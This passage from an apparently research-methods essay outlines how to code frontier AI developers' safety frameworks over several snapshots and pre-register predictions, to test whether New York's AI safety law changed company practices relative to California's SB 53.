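For each developer, two people would independently code every practice as absent, discretionary or firm, without seeing the document's date where possible. Stelling and colleagues already score a phrase like "may consider" below a firm commitment, and they publish the passage behind each score so others can check it. The types of document covered must also stay the same, as their experience shows. SaferAI's first assessment, in 2024, covered all of a company's public documents and the later one covered only frameworks, so a change in score between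 the two could reflect the change of method.

Coders should read all of a company's policies together. For Anthropic, Stelling and colleagues scored only the voluntary policy, which they considered more comprehensive than the compliance framework. That suited their purpose, but in a study of legal effects, coders who did the same would wrongly record that Anthropic dropped nuclear risks in February 2026. It had moved them to the compliance framework.

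Collier says good process tracing begins with snapshots, because nobody can explain a change without knowing what came before it. The essential snapshots are from when a provision is introduced and when the law is signed, and others can be added at the effective date and afterwards. Their dates should follow the provision rather than the bill, since a bill's text often changes. For SB 53's framework duty, the first snapshot belongs on 8 July 2025, six months after Senator Wiener introduced the bill. A change between introduction and signature could be an early response or part of a trend, and a comparison with practices that no rule requires would help separate the two. A change between signature and the effective date is a better candidate for early compliance. Archived web pages can supply most of the older snapshots.

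Assessing 40 practices at 12 developers across five snapshots would require 2,400 judgments per coder. Stelling and colleagues made 780 with a small team, so the work is feasible.

The predictions should be public before 1 January 2027 and specific enough to fail. They might include the following:

- Every large frontier developer operating in New York will appear on the state's list of filings in January.
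- If the act requires more detail than SB 53, as METR believes, developers will replace discretionary statements on its ten framework topics with firm ones by the end of March. They will do so more often than for practices no rule requires.
- If Morrison Foerster is right that the two framework requirements are identical, the rates of change will be similar.

Illinois's framework duty doesn't begin until 2028, which makes the second prediction easier to test. But the first annual framework reviews under California's SB 53 fall due at about the time New York's law takes effect, so a change made then could be a response to either law. Researchers should therefore read developers' published justifications for any changes before attributing them to New York's law.

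The study could also include predictions about documents that are still confidential. Bennett and Checkel recommend this because a correct prediction about unseen evidence strongly supports an explanation. Checkel used interviews to predict what an international organisation's classified minutes would show about its members' behaviour, and the minutes later confirmed the prediction. A researcher could predict now that developers' first quarterly risk summaries for New York will repeat their California ones almost word for word. If New York's oversight office later reported substantial differences, the act would have changed more than the public evidence suggested.
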